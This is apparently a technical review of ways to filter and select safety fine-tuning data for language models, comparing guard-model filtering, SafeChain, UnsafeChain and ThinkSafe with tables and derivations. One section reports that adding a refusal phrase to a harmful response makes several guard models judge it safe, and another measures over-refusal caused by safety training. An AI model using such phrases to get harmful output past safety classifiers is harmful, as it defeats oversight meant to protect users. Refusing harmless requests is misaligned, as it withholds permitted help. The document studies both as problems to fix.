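| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18% | 90.19% |

The method gave its best result with the guard model that had the most false negatives, which is encouraging because that model did badly as a filter. A response that the model wrongly labels safe as a whole may still get low safety scores partway through.

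The extra computation is modest. With Granite Guardian 3.1 2B on eight A40 GPUs, scoring 100 GSM8K examples at five-token intervals took 15 seconds, so 100,000 similar examples would take about four hours. Training is also somewhat slower because the original model has to produce predictions for comparison.

### What the harm bound guarantees

The paper includes a mathematical limit on how harmful the trained model can become. Let $\text{Harm}(\pi)$ be the probability that a model $\pi$ gives a harmful response to a random prompt, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the original model and $\pi_\theta$ as the trained one. Then

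$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \leq \text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}} + \delta_{\text{chunk}}(M)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the two models over a whole response, and $\delta_{\text{chunk}}(M)$ is the guard model's highest false negative rate on harmful chunks of length $M$.

The proof divides harmful responses into two groups. In the first, the guard model scores at least one chunk below its threshold. The proof limits the probability of this group with Pinsker's inequality, under which two distributions with a small KL divergence must give similar probabilities to any event, including the event that a response is harmful. In the second group, every chunk passes. This requires the guard model to miss a harmful chunk, and $\delta_{\text{chunk}}(M)$ limits how often that happens.

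The bound is correct but says little about the guard model. Pinsker's inequality applies to all harmful responses, not just the first group, so it already gives

$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \leq \text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}/2}$$

This tighter bound has no term for the guard model's errors and holds however the developer trained the model. In effect, it means that a model that has barely changed can't have become much more harmful.

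The bound is useful only if the trained model keeps $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ small, and $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ adds up over all the tokens of a response. In the paper's version, the middle term reaches 1 when $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ is 0.5, and an upper limit of 1 or more on a probability rules nothing out. For a 200-token response, 0.5 is an average divergence of only 0.0025 per token, which successful fine-tuning on a new task could easily exceed. The loss doesn't prevent this, because the penalty nearly disappears on text that the guard model classifies as safe. The measured safety scores are therefore much better evidence for the method than the bound is.

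### Refusal phrases as a false sign of safety

Some responses contain both a refusal and a harmful answer. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that many guard models treat the refusal phrase itself as a sign that the response is safe. They inserted a short refusal phrase into responses labeled harmful in the WildGuard test set, leaving all the harmful content in place. They counted how often at least one of three such phrases changed a guard model's verdict from harmful to safe. For comparison, they did the same with three sentences that express no refusal.

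| Guard model | Verdicts changed by a refusal phrase | Verdicts changed by another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
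| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 harmful responses. WildGuard initially caught 67.38% of them, so the refusal phrases cancelled more than half of its correct detections. Llama Guard 3 8B was barely affected in this test, but its rate reached 23.86% under other conditions.

The likely cause is how researchers build training data for guard models. They often get safe responses from safety-trained models, which refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without safety training, which comply. Refusals and safe labels then almost always occur together. In WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts has a harmful label. In GuardReasoner's training data, only 114 of 19,750 refusals have one. A classifier can therefore get these examples right just by recognising a refusal.

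The two Nemotron guard models were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. NVIDIA added 5,200 synthetic safe responses to Aegis2, many of which explain the danger or suggest an alternative instead of just refusing. This fits the explanation, but the guard models also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not train the same guard model on both kinds of data.

They did find a repair that doesn't require retraining the guard model. For each guard model, they searched for the internal components (attention heads and individual neurons) that produced the mistaken verdicts, while checking that the rest of the network still gave the right ones. They then permanently switched those components off. This affected between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components and reduced the average share of changed verdicts from 16.39% to 3.44% across seven guard models. They left out the Nemotron models,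 which had little to repair. The average F1 score on unaltered responses fell by only 0.3 points, and the guard models could still recognise genuine refusals.

When a developer filters training data, a guard model with this fault will tend to keep responses that refuse and then answer anyway. Its false negatives are therefore not a random sample of the harmful responses, and SFT on them will teach the model to do the same. In one test in *Shape it Up!*, a model trained on such responses without a filter learned to refuse and then answer.

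WildGuard's separate refusal label is not a reliable safeguard. In about 62% of the cases where a refusal phrase wrongly changed the model's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal label, so a response that complies could appear in the data as a safe refusal. A developer could delete the refusal sentences from a copy of each response and run the guard model again. This would leave little to flag in a genuine refusal but keep the harmful part of a mixed response. Feng and colleagues tested only the guard models and did not measure how much such errors would harm a model trained on the filtered data.

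Scoring partial responses may not fully solve the problem either, since an early refusal phrase stays in the text that the guard model scores later. The weighted method did well on such responses with Granite Guardian, scoring 91.92% on AdvBench, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that model. WildGuard might do worse in the same role.

### A second test, with a guard model fitted to the data

In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) also compare training with and without a filter. They gave Llama 3 8B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 customer examples that mixed GSM8K problems with harmful examples from BeaverTails. They then used another classifier to label 1,000 of the model's responses to BeaverTails test prompts. Their harmful score is the percentage of these responses labeled harmful.

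| Harmful share of customer data | Harmful score, unfiltered | Harmful score, filtered | GSM8K accuracy, unfiltered | GSM8K accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41.1% | 43.7% |
| 10% | 16.2 | 1.9 | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 57.3 | 1.5 | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| 50% | 71.3 | 1.5 | 37.1% | 38.1% |

Filtering lowered the harmful score to the level seen with clean data, even when half of the examples were harmful. It also improved GSM8K accuracy slightly. These results look far better than those for filtering on the 1-billion-parameter model, but the guard model had a large advantage. Ham and colleagues had fine-tuned it, Llama Guard 3 8B, on BeaverTails and the general instruction dataset Alpaca, so it was trained on the same kind of harmful data that it had to find. The test prompts and the classifier that judged the responses also come from BeaverTails.

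Without that preparation, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of only 64.1 when separating harmful BeaverTails prompts from harmless prompts in another dataset. The experiment therefore shows what a nearly perfect filter can do, but a developer who downloads a guard model and runs it on unfamiliar data may not get the same result. Fine-tuning the guard model on examples from the target dataset may be worthwhile if the developer can label enough of them.

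Another result helps explain why the false negative rate can be misleading. Ham and colleagues kept the harmful share at 10% but increased the customer data from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, raising the number of harmful examples from 100 to 250. Without a filter, the harmful score rose from 16.2 to 63.2. With the fitted guard model as a filter, it stayed between 1.8 and 4.4. The model also trained for longer on the larger dataset, but the number of harmful examples is evidently more informative than their share. A guard model that misses 3% of harmful examples will let through ten times as many in a dataset ten times as large with the same harmful share.

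The filter also worked when the useful data consisted of sentiment or news classification, though accuracy on those tasks fell by 2.5 and 3.8 points. With AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, however, filtering raised the harmful score from 23.7 to 46.5 and the quality score from 32.7 to 67.9. Removing a tenth of the data is unlikely to have caused both increases, so the filtered and unfiltered runs may have differed in some other way. Ham and colleagues' averages for the unfiltered runs in this comparison also don't match the individual scores, which suggests an error in the table.

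Their own method replaces the guard model with a "refusal teacher", a safety-trained model that both filters the data and helps to train the new model. It relies on a pattern in the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing a prompt. Let $f(x)$ be the activations at one layer for prompt $x$. The difference between the average for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones gives a direction:

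$$R = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u} f(x_i^{\text{unsafe}}) - \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s} f(x_i^{\text{safe}})$$

The filter drops an example if the activations for the customer's prompt point in nearly the same direction as $R$. It checks only the prompt, which is enough here because every harmful prompt in the data comes with a harmful response. If some harmful prompts came with good refusals, the filter would delete those too.

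The new model starts from Llama 3 8B before any safety training. It learns from the remaining customer examples while learning to match the teacher's predictions on a separate set of safety examples. Averaged over the four contamination levels, its harmful score was 0.9 and its GSM8K accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 1.7 and 41.3% for ordinary fine-tuning with the fitted guard model.

Ham and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. All four versions trained on safety examples alongside the customer data, so even the version with neither part had a harmful score of only 2.0.

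| Filter | Matching the teacher's predictions | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2.0 | 47.9% |
| no | yes | 2.2 | 46.2% |
| yes | no | 0.6 | 46.5% |
| yes | yes | 0.5 | 49.0% |

The filter produced almost all of the improvement in safety. Used alone, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which Ham and colleagues attribute to having less training data. Matching the teacher's predictions more than made up for this loss.

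## Keeping only prompts whose sampled answers are all safe

The fine-tuning sets in the previous section came with answers, so a filter could only keep or delete them. A developer who generates the answers can sample several for each prompt, but must then decide what to do when only some pass the guard model. If three of five pass, the developer can train on one of those three or discard the prompt. SafeChain, a February 2025 safety dataset for reasoning models, excludes a prompt if any of its five sampled answers is unsafe.

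### How SafeChain's makers built the dataset

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, wanted to make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. Existing safety datasets mostly had answers with no reasoning trace, so the team made its own:

1. It sampled 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset with four kinds of prompt, taking 12,500 of each. Plain prompts ask for something directly. Adversarial prompts wrap the request in role-play or a hypothetical story. Each type comes in a harmful version and a benign version, and the adversarial benign prompts only look like attacks.
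2. R1-Distill-Llama-70B (R1-70B below), a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama 3.3, wrote five responses to each prompt.
3. Llama Guard checked all five, and the team dropped the prompt if any of them was unsafe.
4. For each remaining prompt, the team picked one of the five responses at random as the training example.

The team chose Llama Guard after testing it against three other ways of detecting unsafe responses. They labelled 272 responses from six reasoning models by hand, and Llama Guard matched 88.2% of their labels, compared with 80.9% for the next best classifier. Llama Guard still misclassified about one response in eight, at least on the prompts in this test, which came from StrongReject, a set of requests that violate common content policies.

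Jiang and colleagues treat the reasoning trace and the final answer as a single response, so they presumably ran Llama Guard on both. When they checked the two parts separately on StrongReject, 22.4% of the responses from DeepSeek's R1 models had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. A filter applied only to final answers would have let responses like these into the training data.

The finished dataset has 40,000 pairs:

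| Kind of prompt | Sampled | In the final dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benign | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88.4% |
| Adversarial benign | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88.4% |
| Plain harmful | 12,500 | 8,591 | 68.7% |
| Adversarial harmful | 12,500 | 9,297 | 74.4% |
| All | 50,000 | 40,000 | 80.0% |

These shares may not all be true survival rates. Exactly 40,000 prompts remained and the two benign categories lost the same number, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The team probably kept every harmful prompt that passed and trimmed each benign category to 11,056 to reach a round total. If so, more than 88.4% of the benign prompts passed, while the harmful shares are accurate, and the rule removed 7,112 of the 25,000 harmful prompts, or 28.4%.

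### What the rule does to hard prompts

If the five responses to a prompt with acceptance rate $a$ are drawn independently, they all pass with probability $a^5$. A more lenient rule would keep the prompt if at least one response passed, which happens with probability $1-(1-a)^5$.

| Acceptance rate $a$ | Kept if all five pass | Kept if any of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | over 99.9% |
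| 0.9 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 67% |

A hard prompt is one to which the model often or always gives an unsafe response. The all-safe rule removes nearly all hard prompts, even though most would have produced at least one usable response. For example, from a pool of 500 prompts with $a = 0.95$ and 500 with $a = 0.5$, the all-safe rule keeps about 387 of the easier prompts and 16 of the harder ones, so the harder half of the pool becomes 4% of the dataset. The lenient rule keeps all 500 easier prompts and about 484 of the harder ones.

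Acceptance rates do vary this much between prompts. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses from R1-70B to each of 50 adversarial WildJailbreak prompts. Llama Guard accepted 71.6% of the responses overall, and it accepted all five responses to 52% of the prompts. If every prompt had the same 71.6% acceptance rate, only about 19% would have had all five accepted. The model must therefore have answered many of the prompts safely almost every time and others much less reliably. The all-safe rule mostly keeps prompts from the first group.

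There is a reasonable argument for being strict, because the guard model misses some unsafe responses and the experiments on contaminated data showed that a handful of misses can do a lot of damage. The rule makes the dataset cleaner only by discarding the prompts that produce most of the misses. It doesn't make the chosen response to any given prompt safer. If the guard model's errors are independent, the verdicts on the other four responses carry no extra information about the fifth once the prompt's acceptance rate is fixed.

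Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard prompts safely half the time, and the guard model misses 10% of unsafe responses but never flags a safe one. With one draw per prompt, the developer keeps 550 responses, 50 of them unsafe. With the all-safe rule, the developer keeps about 50, of which 4 or 5 are unsafe. The unsafe share is about 9% in both cases. The stricter rule removes about 45 more unsafe responses but also loses about 450 safe ones, which would have shown the model how to handle prompts it often gets wrong.

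Wrong flags also add up over five checks. If a guard model flags 4% of safe responses at random, checking one response per prompt removes 4% of harmless prompts, while requiring all five to pass removes 18%. SafeChain lost at most 11.6% of its benign prompts, so Llama Guard either flagged fewer than 4% of their safe responses or flagged the same prompts repeatedly.

### What SafeChain achieved in its makers' tests

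The team fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B. For comparison, it also trained them on WJ-40K, which pairs the same 40,000 prompts with GPT-3.5 responses that have no reasoning traces. Each safety score is the percentage of responses that Llama Guard labelled safe. LiveCodeBench tests programming and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Model | Training data | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 |
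|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | none | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% | 83.4% |
| R1-7B | SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% | 83.6% |
| R1-7B | WJ-40K | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% | 79.4% |
| R1-8B | none | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% | 86.6% |
| R1-8B | SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% | 83.2% |
| R1-8B | WJ-40K | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% | 70.0% |

SafeChain made both models moderately safer and left their LiveCodeBench scores intact. The GPT-3.5 answers made them far safer but cut those scores by more than half. Jiang and colleagues attribute the high safety scores to GPT-3.5's strict moderation.

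Another explanation is that WJ-40K taught the models to answer without reasoning. In a separate experiment, the team forced R1-7B to begin its response with an empty reasoning trace. With no training at all, its StrongReject score rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. If training on short answers had a similar effect, that would explain both the safety gain and the loss on difficult programming problems. (Scores on two easier programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, rose with both datasets.)

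The WJ-40K result also complicates the case against the all-safe rule. WJ-40K and SafeChain both lack the prompts that R1-70B found hard, yet a model trained on WJ-40K scored over 95%. The missing prompts therefore can't be the only reason SafeChain did worse, and the responses clearly matter too.

### Two retests with different results

Other researchers have not consistently reproduced SafeChain's gains. In *UnsafeChain*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) trained the same two models on SafeChain. R1-8B's safe-response rate on StrongReject rose from 31.6% to 42.5%, a smaller gain than in the original paper. R1-7B's rate fell from 31.9% to 26.5%, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found a 17-point rise. The 5-point fall on roughly 300 prompts could be chance, but R1-7B showed no improvement like the one originally reported.

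Unlike the original, the retest by Tomar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, down from 8,192, and their published code stops after 512. Reasoning models often write longer traces, so the guard model may often have judged an unfinished one. The team lists both differences among its possible explanations and concludes that small changes in setup can have large effects on safety results.

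*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeChain on seven models, again with LoRA. It reports the percentage of harmful responses, so lower scores are better.

| Model | StrongReject before | StrongReject after | WildJailbreak before | WildJailbreak after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.45% | 72.84% | 52.80% | 49.60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.10% | 57.51% | 51.10% | 43.85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.31% | 41.21% | 43.00% | 39.65% |
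| Qwen3-8B | 4.47% | 38.95% | 38.35% | 36.42% |
| R1-1.5B | 82.11% | 76.68% | 51.55% | 46.95% |
| R1-7B | 63.58% | 54.63% | 53.15% | 45.85% |
| R1-8B | 53.99% | 46.33% | 49.70% | 42.45% |

All seven models improved on WildJailbreak, the source of SafeChain's prompts. On StrongReject, the three R1 models improved and the four Qwen3 models got worse. Qwen3-8B was already very safe on this test, but training on 40,000 examples that had passed a safety check made it produce almost nine times as many harmful responses.

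The teacher's safety may be part of the explanation. R1-70B gave harmful responses to 44.7% of StrongReject prompts in Jiang and colleagues' tests. After training on its answers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had rates of 41% and 39%. They may have learned the teacher's general willingness to engage with requests, even though each answer had passed the filter. This doesn't explain why Qwen3-0.6B, which started out less safe than the teacher, also became less safe. Lee and colleagues name the teacher as the full DeepSeek-R1, not R1-70B, which is probably a slip but could mean that they used different data.

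*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) also reports poor results for SafeChain. It compares five ways of training reasoning models for safety, and SafeChain has the highest attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response), at 22.3% on StrongReject and 47.0% on WildJailbreak. The paper's own model, which learned from only 50 safety examples, has rates of 8.1% and 24.6%. The five models may not have had the same starting point, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

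### The same rule without a teacher

Lee and colleagues also tried the all-safe rule on a model's own samples, so a less safe teacher could not be the cause of a poor result. They drew five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, kept the prompt only if Llama Guard 3 classified all five as safe, and trained on one of the five. Their safety average combines harmful response rates on three tests with the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after.

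Training therefore achieved nothing. The paper attributes this to the selection rule, which keeps a prompt with a probability equal to the fifth power of the model's chance of answering it safely. The rule therefore strongly favours prompts that the model already handles safely, and the model has little to learn from another safe answer to those.

Their own method, which asks the model to refuse harmful prompts while it generates the training data, reduced the same average to 4.5%. Its prompts came from SafeChain, so they had already passed the all-safe rule with SafeChain's teacher. The method still produced a large improvement, so it evidently matters whose responses the developer uses to select the prompts. A prompt that is easy for a 70-billion-parameter teacher may still be hard for the student. If the samples come from the student, the rule removes the prompts on which the student fails.

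### UnsafeChain's answer to hard prompts

Tomar and colleagues respond to this problem with UnsafeChain, a dataset that appeared in December 2025 and is built from the prompts SafeChain's rule would discard. They argue that easy prompts may be enough to teach a strong model the habit of reasoning about safety, but that a weaker model also needs to see how to deal with hard ones.

They ran prompts through R1-8B and checked each response with the original 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard. If the response was safe, they discarded the prompt. If it was unsafe, GPT-4.1 wrote a safe response with a reasoning trace, and they added the prompt and new response to the dataset after the pair passed a second Llama Guard check. SafeChain does the opposite and drops a prompt when it gets an unsafe response.

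The result was 13,604 training pairs. WildJailbreak supplied 10,000 of the prompts and StrongReject 213. The rest came from sources less related to jailbreaks: 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 774 programming tasks from MBPP, 617 factual questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF.

The team also made two subsets of 1,000 examples. One is a random sample of the full set. The other contains only prompts whose original response was unsafe or factually wrong, including 126 from StrongReject. The team compared both subsets with STAR-1, an earlier dataset of the same size. STAR-1 contains answers to harmful prompts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when given safety guidelines, and includes only those that GPT-4o gave full marks on three criteria.

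The table shows the percentage of safe responses from R1-8B, R1-7B and R1-1.5B, in that order, after training on each dataset. None of UnsafeChain's training prompts came from JailbreakBench.

| Training data | WildJailbreak | StrongReject | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.8 / 60.8 / 38.4 | 31.6 / 31.9 / 9.0 | 53.0 / 52.0 / 1.0 |
| SafeChain (40,000) | 68.0 / 62.4 / 50.8 | 42.5 / 26.5 / 13.0 | 59.0 / 54.3 / 51.0 |
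| STAR-1 (1,000) | 67.6 / 65.2 / 36.4 | 48.0 / 31.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 54.7 / 50.0 |
| UnsafeChain, random 1,000 | 65.6 / 61.6 / 37.2 | 35.0 / 26.0 / 7.0 | 56.0 / 52.7 / 44.3 |
| UnsafeChain, hard 1,000 | 73.6 / 62.0 / 35.2 | 44.0 / 30.0 / 9.0 | 59.7 / 51.3 / 47.7 |
| UnsafeChain, full (13,604) | 77.2 / 74.8 / 64.8 | 49.0 / 58.0 / 48.0 | 59.7 / 52.3 / 53.0 |

The WildJailbreak column is the best evidence for UnsafeChain. SafeChain's prompts all come from WildJailbreak, and it has three times as many examples, yet all three models did 9 to 14 points better when trained on UnsafeChain. But on JailbreakBench, the two datasets are within about 2 points of each other, and SafeChain is ahead on R1-7B. UnsafeChain has a large advantage only on benchmarks that also supplied some of its training prompts.

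Tomar and colleagues claim 21 wins in 36 settings (twelve scores for each of three models). In the abstract they attribute these wins to the full UnsafeChain dataset, but in the body of the paper they attribute them to its hard subset, compared with STAR-1. The published scores support the abstract. The full dataset is best or tied for best in 21 settings, while the hard subset beats STAR-1 in 15, loses in 17 and ties in 4. Eleven of the full dataset's wins come from the 15 settings where the benchmark also supplied training prompts. The other 10 come from the remaining 21 settings, and half of those 10 are in mathematics and programming.

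Comparing the two subsets comes closest to isolating the effect of hard prompts, because they are the same size and GPT-4.1 wrote the responses in both. For R1-8B, training on the hard subset gave better results than training on the random one, by 8 points on WildJailbreak, 9 on StrongReject and nearly 4 on JailbreakBench. For the two smaller models, the differences were at most 4 points, and neither subset was consistently better. So hard prompts seem to help the largest model, but there is little sign that they help the weaker ones, which the authors expected to need them most.

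The authors also conclude that the quality of safety data matters more than its quantity, but the safety scores of the smaller models suggest otherwise. On StrongReject, R1-7B scored 30% after training on the hard subset and 58% after training on the full dataset. R1-1.5B scored 9% and 48%.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports better results with small datasets. Training on 40,000 unfiltered WildJailbreak examples cut attack success rates from 19.0–38.0% to 1.0–2.5%. The paper reports comparable safety with just 700 examples chosen by its own selection method.

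### What the comparison with SafeChain cannot isolate

UnsafeChain differs from SafeChain in more than its choice of prompts, so the comparison can't show how much the hard prompts contributed.

The biggest difference is the teacher. GPT-4.1 wrote UnsafeChain's responses and R1-70B wrote SafeChain's. In the WJ-40K experiment, changing the teacher and response format raised a safety score by 40 points even though the prompts stayed the same. A fair test would also have GPT-4.1 answer SafeChain's prompts, but Tomar and colleagues didn't run one.

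The paper describes GPT-4.1's work as correction and says that it teaches models to recover from unsafe outputs. But its published prompt for GPT-4.1 has a space for the user's request and none for the unsafe response, and the student doesn't train on the unsafe response either. The student learns from an ordinary example of a stronger model answering a difficult request safely. That may well be useful, but it doesn't show a model recovering from an unsafe output.

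Many of the training prompts may not be hard. The hard subset contains all 126 StrongReject prompts with an unsafe original response, but the full dataset has 213 StrongReject prompts, so the other 87 must have entered in some other way. Llama Guard is also unlikely to have classified responses to the mathematics and programming examples as unsafe. Those examples probably help explain why UnsafeChain preserved mathematics and programming skills better than SafeChain, which has no such examples.

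Five of the eleven benchmarks supplied training prompts for UnsafeChain as well as test prompts. The test prompts were separate but had the same style as the training prompts. SafeChain had this advantage only on WildJailbreak. The StrongReject scores may not come from the same test. UnsafeChain's scores are whole percentages, which is consistent with the 100 prompts set aside for testing. R1-8B with SafeChain scored 42.49%, which is impossible with one response to each of 100 prompts but matches 133 out of 313.

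The limit on response length may also have lowered the scores of models trained on SafeChain, which contains long traces. In Tomar and colleagues' tests, R1-7B scored 78.6% on GSM8K before training on SafeChain and 28.3% after. In Lee and colleagues' tests, which allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, the same model went from 90.3% to 89.8% after training on the same dataset. The short limit or the way Tomar and colleagues extracted answers therefore probably caused most of the apparent loss of mathematical ability.

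None of the benchmarks specifically measures over-refusal. A model could raise its safety scores by refusing more requests of every kind, and the comparison would show this only indirectly.

### Choosing hard prompts by sampling 64 answers

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, May 2026) does measure over-refusal, and its method doesn't need a stronger model to write the answers. Two chat models from Meta, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, each generated 64 responses to each of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Three guard models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) judged every response. A prompt's harmful rate is the share of a model's 64 responses to it that a majority of the guards judged harmful.

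For the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful response, and the team left them out because there was nothing to correct. Only 5 prompts produced harmful responses every time. The remaining 2,388 produced both safe and harmful responses, so one of the model's own safe responses could serve as the training example. For the 3B model, 2,488 prompts produced both kinds of response and 8 produced only harmful ones.

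Judging by these numbers, a developer rarely needs GPT-4.1 to get a safe response to a hard prompt, provided the model has already had safety training and the developer can draw enough samples. Even at an acceptance rate of 0.05, the chance of at least one safe response in 64 draws is about 96%. SafeChain's rule, which requires all five sampled responses to be safe, would have discarded most of these prompts. For the 8B model, it would have kept at most about 34 of the 436 prompts with a harmful rate of 40% or more.

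The team sorted the prompts by harmful rate and trained each model on the hardest half, which for the 8B model included prompts it failed only about 9% of the time. Another run used a random half of the same prompts. Two further runs mixed the harmful prompts one to one with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with one of the model's own helpful answers. The table gives percentages for the 8B model and then the 3B model.

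| Training data | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.5 / 20.1 | 22.4 / 14.3 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| hardest half | 2.1 / 1.1 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 32.0 / 55.1 |
| random half | 3.1 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 91.4 | 35.7 / 43.5 |
| hardest half, mixed with harmless | 5.1 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 66.2 | 14.3 / 19.0 |
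| random half, mixed with harmless | 7.9 / 6.8 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 16.7 / 13.7 |

Training on the hard prompts alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models also refused most harmless prompts that resembled attacks. The 3B model refused more than half of the plain harmless prompts too. These refusals are unsurprising because every training prompt was harmful and a guard model accepts a refusal as readily as a helpful answer. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the jump, since a control run on ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of the attack-like prompts by only 10 points on the 8B model and 3 on the 3B model.

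Adding the harmless prompts undid much of the damage and reduced safety only a little. But the 8B model trained on the hardest half still refused 49% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts, more than twice its original rate.

The choice between the hardest half of the prompts and a random half mattered mainly in the mixed runs. There, training on the hardest half led to fewer successful attacks on both models (5.1% versus 7.9%, and 3.4% versus 6.8%) but many more refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues accept that this is a trade-off. Choosing the hardest prompts makes a model more cautious, but not necessarily better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

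The experiment also has no run that includes the 2,607 prompts that never failed, so it can't show how much leaving them out helped the models. The results come from two models in the same family, neither of which writes reasoning traces. The team looked at the distribution of harmful rates before deciding to report results at the halfway point.

SafeChain avoids over-refusal, possibly because more than half of its prompts are benign. In Lee and colleagues' tests, none of the seven models trained on it refused more than 2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set designed to provoke over-refusal. XSTest is probably easier than harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, so refusal rates on the two aren't directly comparable.

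For the few prompts that always fail, Gupta and colleagues suggest taking a safe answer from a stronger model, having the target model rewrite it in its own words, and checking the result with the same three guard models. They haven't tested this yet. It would make little difference for Llama 3 8B, which had 5 such prompts in 5,000, but a model with weaker safety training would probably have many more.

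## Training a model on its own answers that pass the filter

A developer who trains a model on its own safe answers doesn't need a stronger teacher, but must somehow get safe answers to hard prompts from a model that seldom gives them. Gupta and colleagues drew 64 samples per prompt. Lee and colleagues draw only one, but they tell the model to refuse while it writes the training data. Their method, ThinkSafe, has four steps:

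1. The developer takes the prompts from SafeChain, each with its label of harmful or benign.
2. A frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change, answers every prompt once. Before each harmful prompt the developer adds: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Benign prompts get no instruction.
3. Llama Guard 3 checks all the responses, and the developer drops those it labels unsafe.
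4. The model trains on the remaining reasoning traces and answers. The instruction is gone from the prompts, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

*RealSafe-R1* describes an earlier use of explicit refusal instructions, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote 15,000 traces for smaller models distilled from it. In ThinkSafe, each model writes its own traces instead.

The instruction leaves few responses for the guard model to reject. Llama Guard 3 rejected 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts, or about 29 if the team used all 17,888 harmful prompts in SafeChain. It rejected 4.84% for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.86% for R1-1.5B, the least safe of the models.

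### The closest distribution that passes the filter

Lee and colleagues justify training on a model's own answers with a short piece of mathematics. Fix one prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$. If $a$ is again the acceptance rate, sampling from the model and discarding the rejected responses gives the accepted distribution:

$$p^{+}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{a} \text{ if the guard accepts } y, \qquad p^{+}(y) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

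Suppose a model gives a detailed refusal with probability 0.3, a curt refusal with probability 0.1 and a harmful answer with probability 0.6. The guard model accepts both refusals, so $a = 0.4$, and the accepted distribution has 75% detailed refusals and 25% curt ones, the same 3:1 ratio as before filtering.

KL divergence again measures the distance from the original model. For any distribution $q$, it is

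$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

This is the average, over responses drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how much likelier $q$ makes them than $p$ does.

Now let $q$ be any distribution that contains only accepted responses. For these responses $p(y) = a\,p^{+}(y)$, and substituting this into the formula splits the divergence in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log a + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^{+})$$

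The first term is the same for every choice of $q$. The second is zero when $q = p^{+}$ and positive otherwise. So of all the distributions whose answers all pass the filter, the distribution of the model's own accepted answers is the closest to the original model.

For its answers to always pass the filter, the model must change by at least $-\log a$. This minimum is about 0.11 at an acceptance rate of 0.9 and about 3.0 at 0.05, so hard prompts require a large change no matter who writes the answers.

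A teacher's accepted answers add the second term. In the example, the first term, which is unavoidable, is $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92. If a teacher gave 25% detailed refusals and 75% curt ones, the second term would add about 0.55, for a total of 1.47. The student would have to learn the teacher's tendency toward curt refusals, which has nothing to do with safety.

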